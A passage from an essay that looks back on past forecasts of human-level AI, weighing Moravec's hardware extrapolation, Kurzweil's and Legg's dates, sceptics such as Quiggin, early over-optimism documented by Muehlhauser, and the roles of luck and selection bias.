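4. **Multiply by the doubling time.** At 18 months per doubling, this takes about 25 years, which gives 2023.

In general,

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

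The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, so if the brain needs ten times as much as Moravec thought, the date moves back by only five years. If each synapse is a million times as complicated as his estimate implied, which Kassan thought possible, the date moves back by 30 years, to about 2053. A forecaster also has to assume that computers will keep improving at the same rate and that somebody will write the programs.

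A critic in 2006 could fairly call the result a guess, because no machine had ever matched a brain and so no one could check step 2. The economist John Quiggin challenged the assumption about future computers in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026). He noted that the chip industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. This was too cautious, since the fastest supercomputer of late 2025 was about 6,400 times as fast as that of late 2005, partly because it contained many more chips. But Quiggin had a good reason for his doubt, and he was right that Kurzweil's promises about tiny medical robots in the bloodstream rested on little real progress.

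The missing programs were a bigger gap, which Kurzweil filled by extrapolating another trend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his claim that the resolution of brain scanning, and the amount of data and modelling based on it, were doubling every year. He concluded that software copied from the brain would be ready by the end of the 2020s, in time for the hardware. But in 2024 the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult animal's brain was a fruit fly's, and brain scans have contributed very little to language models. Hawkins was also relying on neuroscience. Kurzweil got the decade about right for conversation but was wrong about how it would be achieved.

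Legg's reasoning was better. He thought neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to AI for at least five years. He expected "deep belief networks", a kind of neural network Hinton had developed, and several related methods to do what the cortex does within ten years. He had also read that graphics cards trained these networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors. He made this prediction nearly three years before AlexNet. Most of the methods he listed did not become dominant, but he had picked the right area of research.

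He also explained that faster computers should help produce the programs by letting researchers test more ideas and use methods that waste computing power. Moravec had similarly argued in 1997 that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. The history of AlexNet supports the claim that faster computers help cause progress in AI, a possibility that Aaronson and Kassan did not take seriously enough.

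Even so, Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second is an estimate of what a working brain does, not of what it takes to train a machine to match one. High-end graphics cards for home computers could do that many simple calculations per second by the early 2020s. At this speed, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken about 12,000 years to train. Meta trained it in months because it could afford thousands of faster chips. Moravec had expected the necessary hardware to appear "in cheap machines". He did not allow for the computation needed for training, or for companies willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. These two omissions pushed his date in opposite directions, so it is partly a coincidence that it still came out near the right decade for language.

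The extrapolation failed for robots. A computer as powerful as Moravec's estimate of the brain cannot yet do a household's laundry, because the task takes more than computing power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing any such trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still hold. Steady growth in computing power passes this test because it had already continued through several changes of technology. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which puts biological evolution and human technology on the same accelerating curve, fails because a meteor or a worse plague could have shifted its dates by centuries or millions of years.

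### How over-optimistic had AI researchers been?

Kapor and Kassan both cited the field's broken promises. Muehlhauser, who had warned about the AI@50 poll, later checked that record against the original sources. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate that optimism (Muehlhauser 2016).

The most quoted example is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. He was wrong about the twenty years, but people still do much of the work he expected them to keep.

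Another famous prediction comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, which quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as able to explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Some early forecasts were as bad as their reputation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off explosive progress in science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Simon forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Others were more careful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single part has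 an easily described function and groups of parts work together. That is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he wrote that research on such networks had a long-range future, but that he did not expect spectacular results for a decade or two. He had identified the right approach, but he was too optimistic by about thirty years if AlexNet is the first spectacular result.

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups' dates had all passed by 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic, although few were as rash as the famous quotations suggest. At AI@50, about four fifths of voters chose more than 50 years or never. Although the two audiences differed, the comparison fits Muehlhauser's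 conclusion that researchers learned from the failures of the 1960s and mostly stopped predicting human-level AI. Even the 1980s boom focused on commercial programs for narrow tasks.

By 2006, sceptics who cited the 1960s were warning about a mistake that most researchers had stopped making. The old failures justified distrust of anyone who had one success, such as a program that played draughts, and expected the rest to follow within a decade. They were weaker evidence against Moravec or Legg, who used a different argument. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three extrapolated from computing power. The hardware predictions in that argument had a good record, but the link from hardware to intelligence was still untested.

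### Luck and hindsight

Legg and Kurzweil are easy to pick out now that their dates look plausible, but a lucky guess can also look far-sighted in hindsight. If 20 people had each picked a decade of this century at random for the arrival of human-level AI, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one of them had named the decade that turned out to be right.

Habit can produce the same effect. Forecasters have often put AI about twenty years away, no matter what year it was, so those who say it twenty years before AI arrives will be right. Good's moving date fits this pattern, and Moravec's may too. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes his 1988 forecast of computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The site is a poor guide to how often optimists are wrong, because it sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", with no category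 for those that came true. It also still attributes the Life quotation to Minsky.

Kurzweil and Legg are harder to dismiss this way because they kept their dates. Since 1999, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date a machine will pass the Turing test. Legg settled on the mid-2020s at about the same time and has since moved his date by only a few years. A predicted date that barely changes in 25 years, while the event seems to get closer, is better evidence of a sound method than one that keeps changing.

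But their agreement with Vinge and Moravec is weaker evidence than it seems. Muehlhauser counted 18 of the 65 forecasts in one collection as the work of a close-knit group of futurists who had been talking to one another since the 1990s. People who share ideas and extrapolate the same curve will reach similar dates. The choice of whom to survey can also make almost any view look like the consensus. In a survey from a 2009 conference of people trying to build human-level AI, published in h+ Magazine, most expected it fairly soon. The AI@50 audience had voted the other way three years earlier.

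In the comments on Legg's post, Carl Shulman, who later wrote with Bostrom about the difficulty of evolving AI, questioned how Legg could put 90% on an 18-year window when other capable people disagreed. Shulman mentioned Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert on both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and computing gave estimates like his, and admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

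His range also changed more than he acknowledged. At the end of 2011 he said his forecast was unchanged, but in an interview published around then he gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would come after 2050. His original forecast had given only a 10% chance to all dates before 2018 and after 2036 combined. The later range was more sensible, because a graph of supercomputer speeds couldn't show how long it would take to find the right program.
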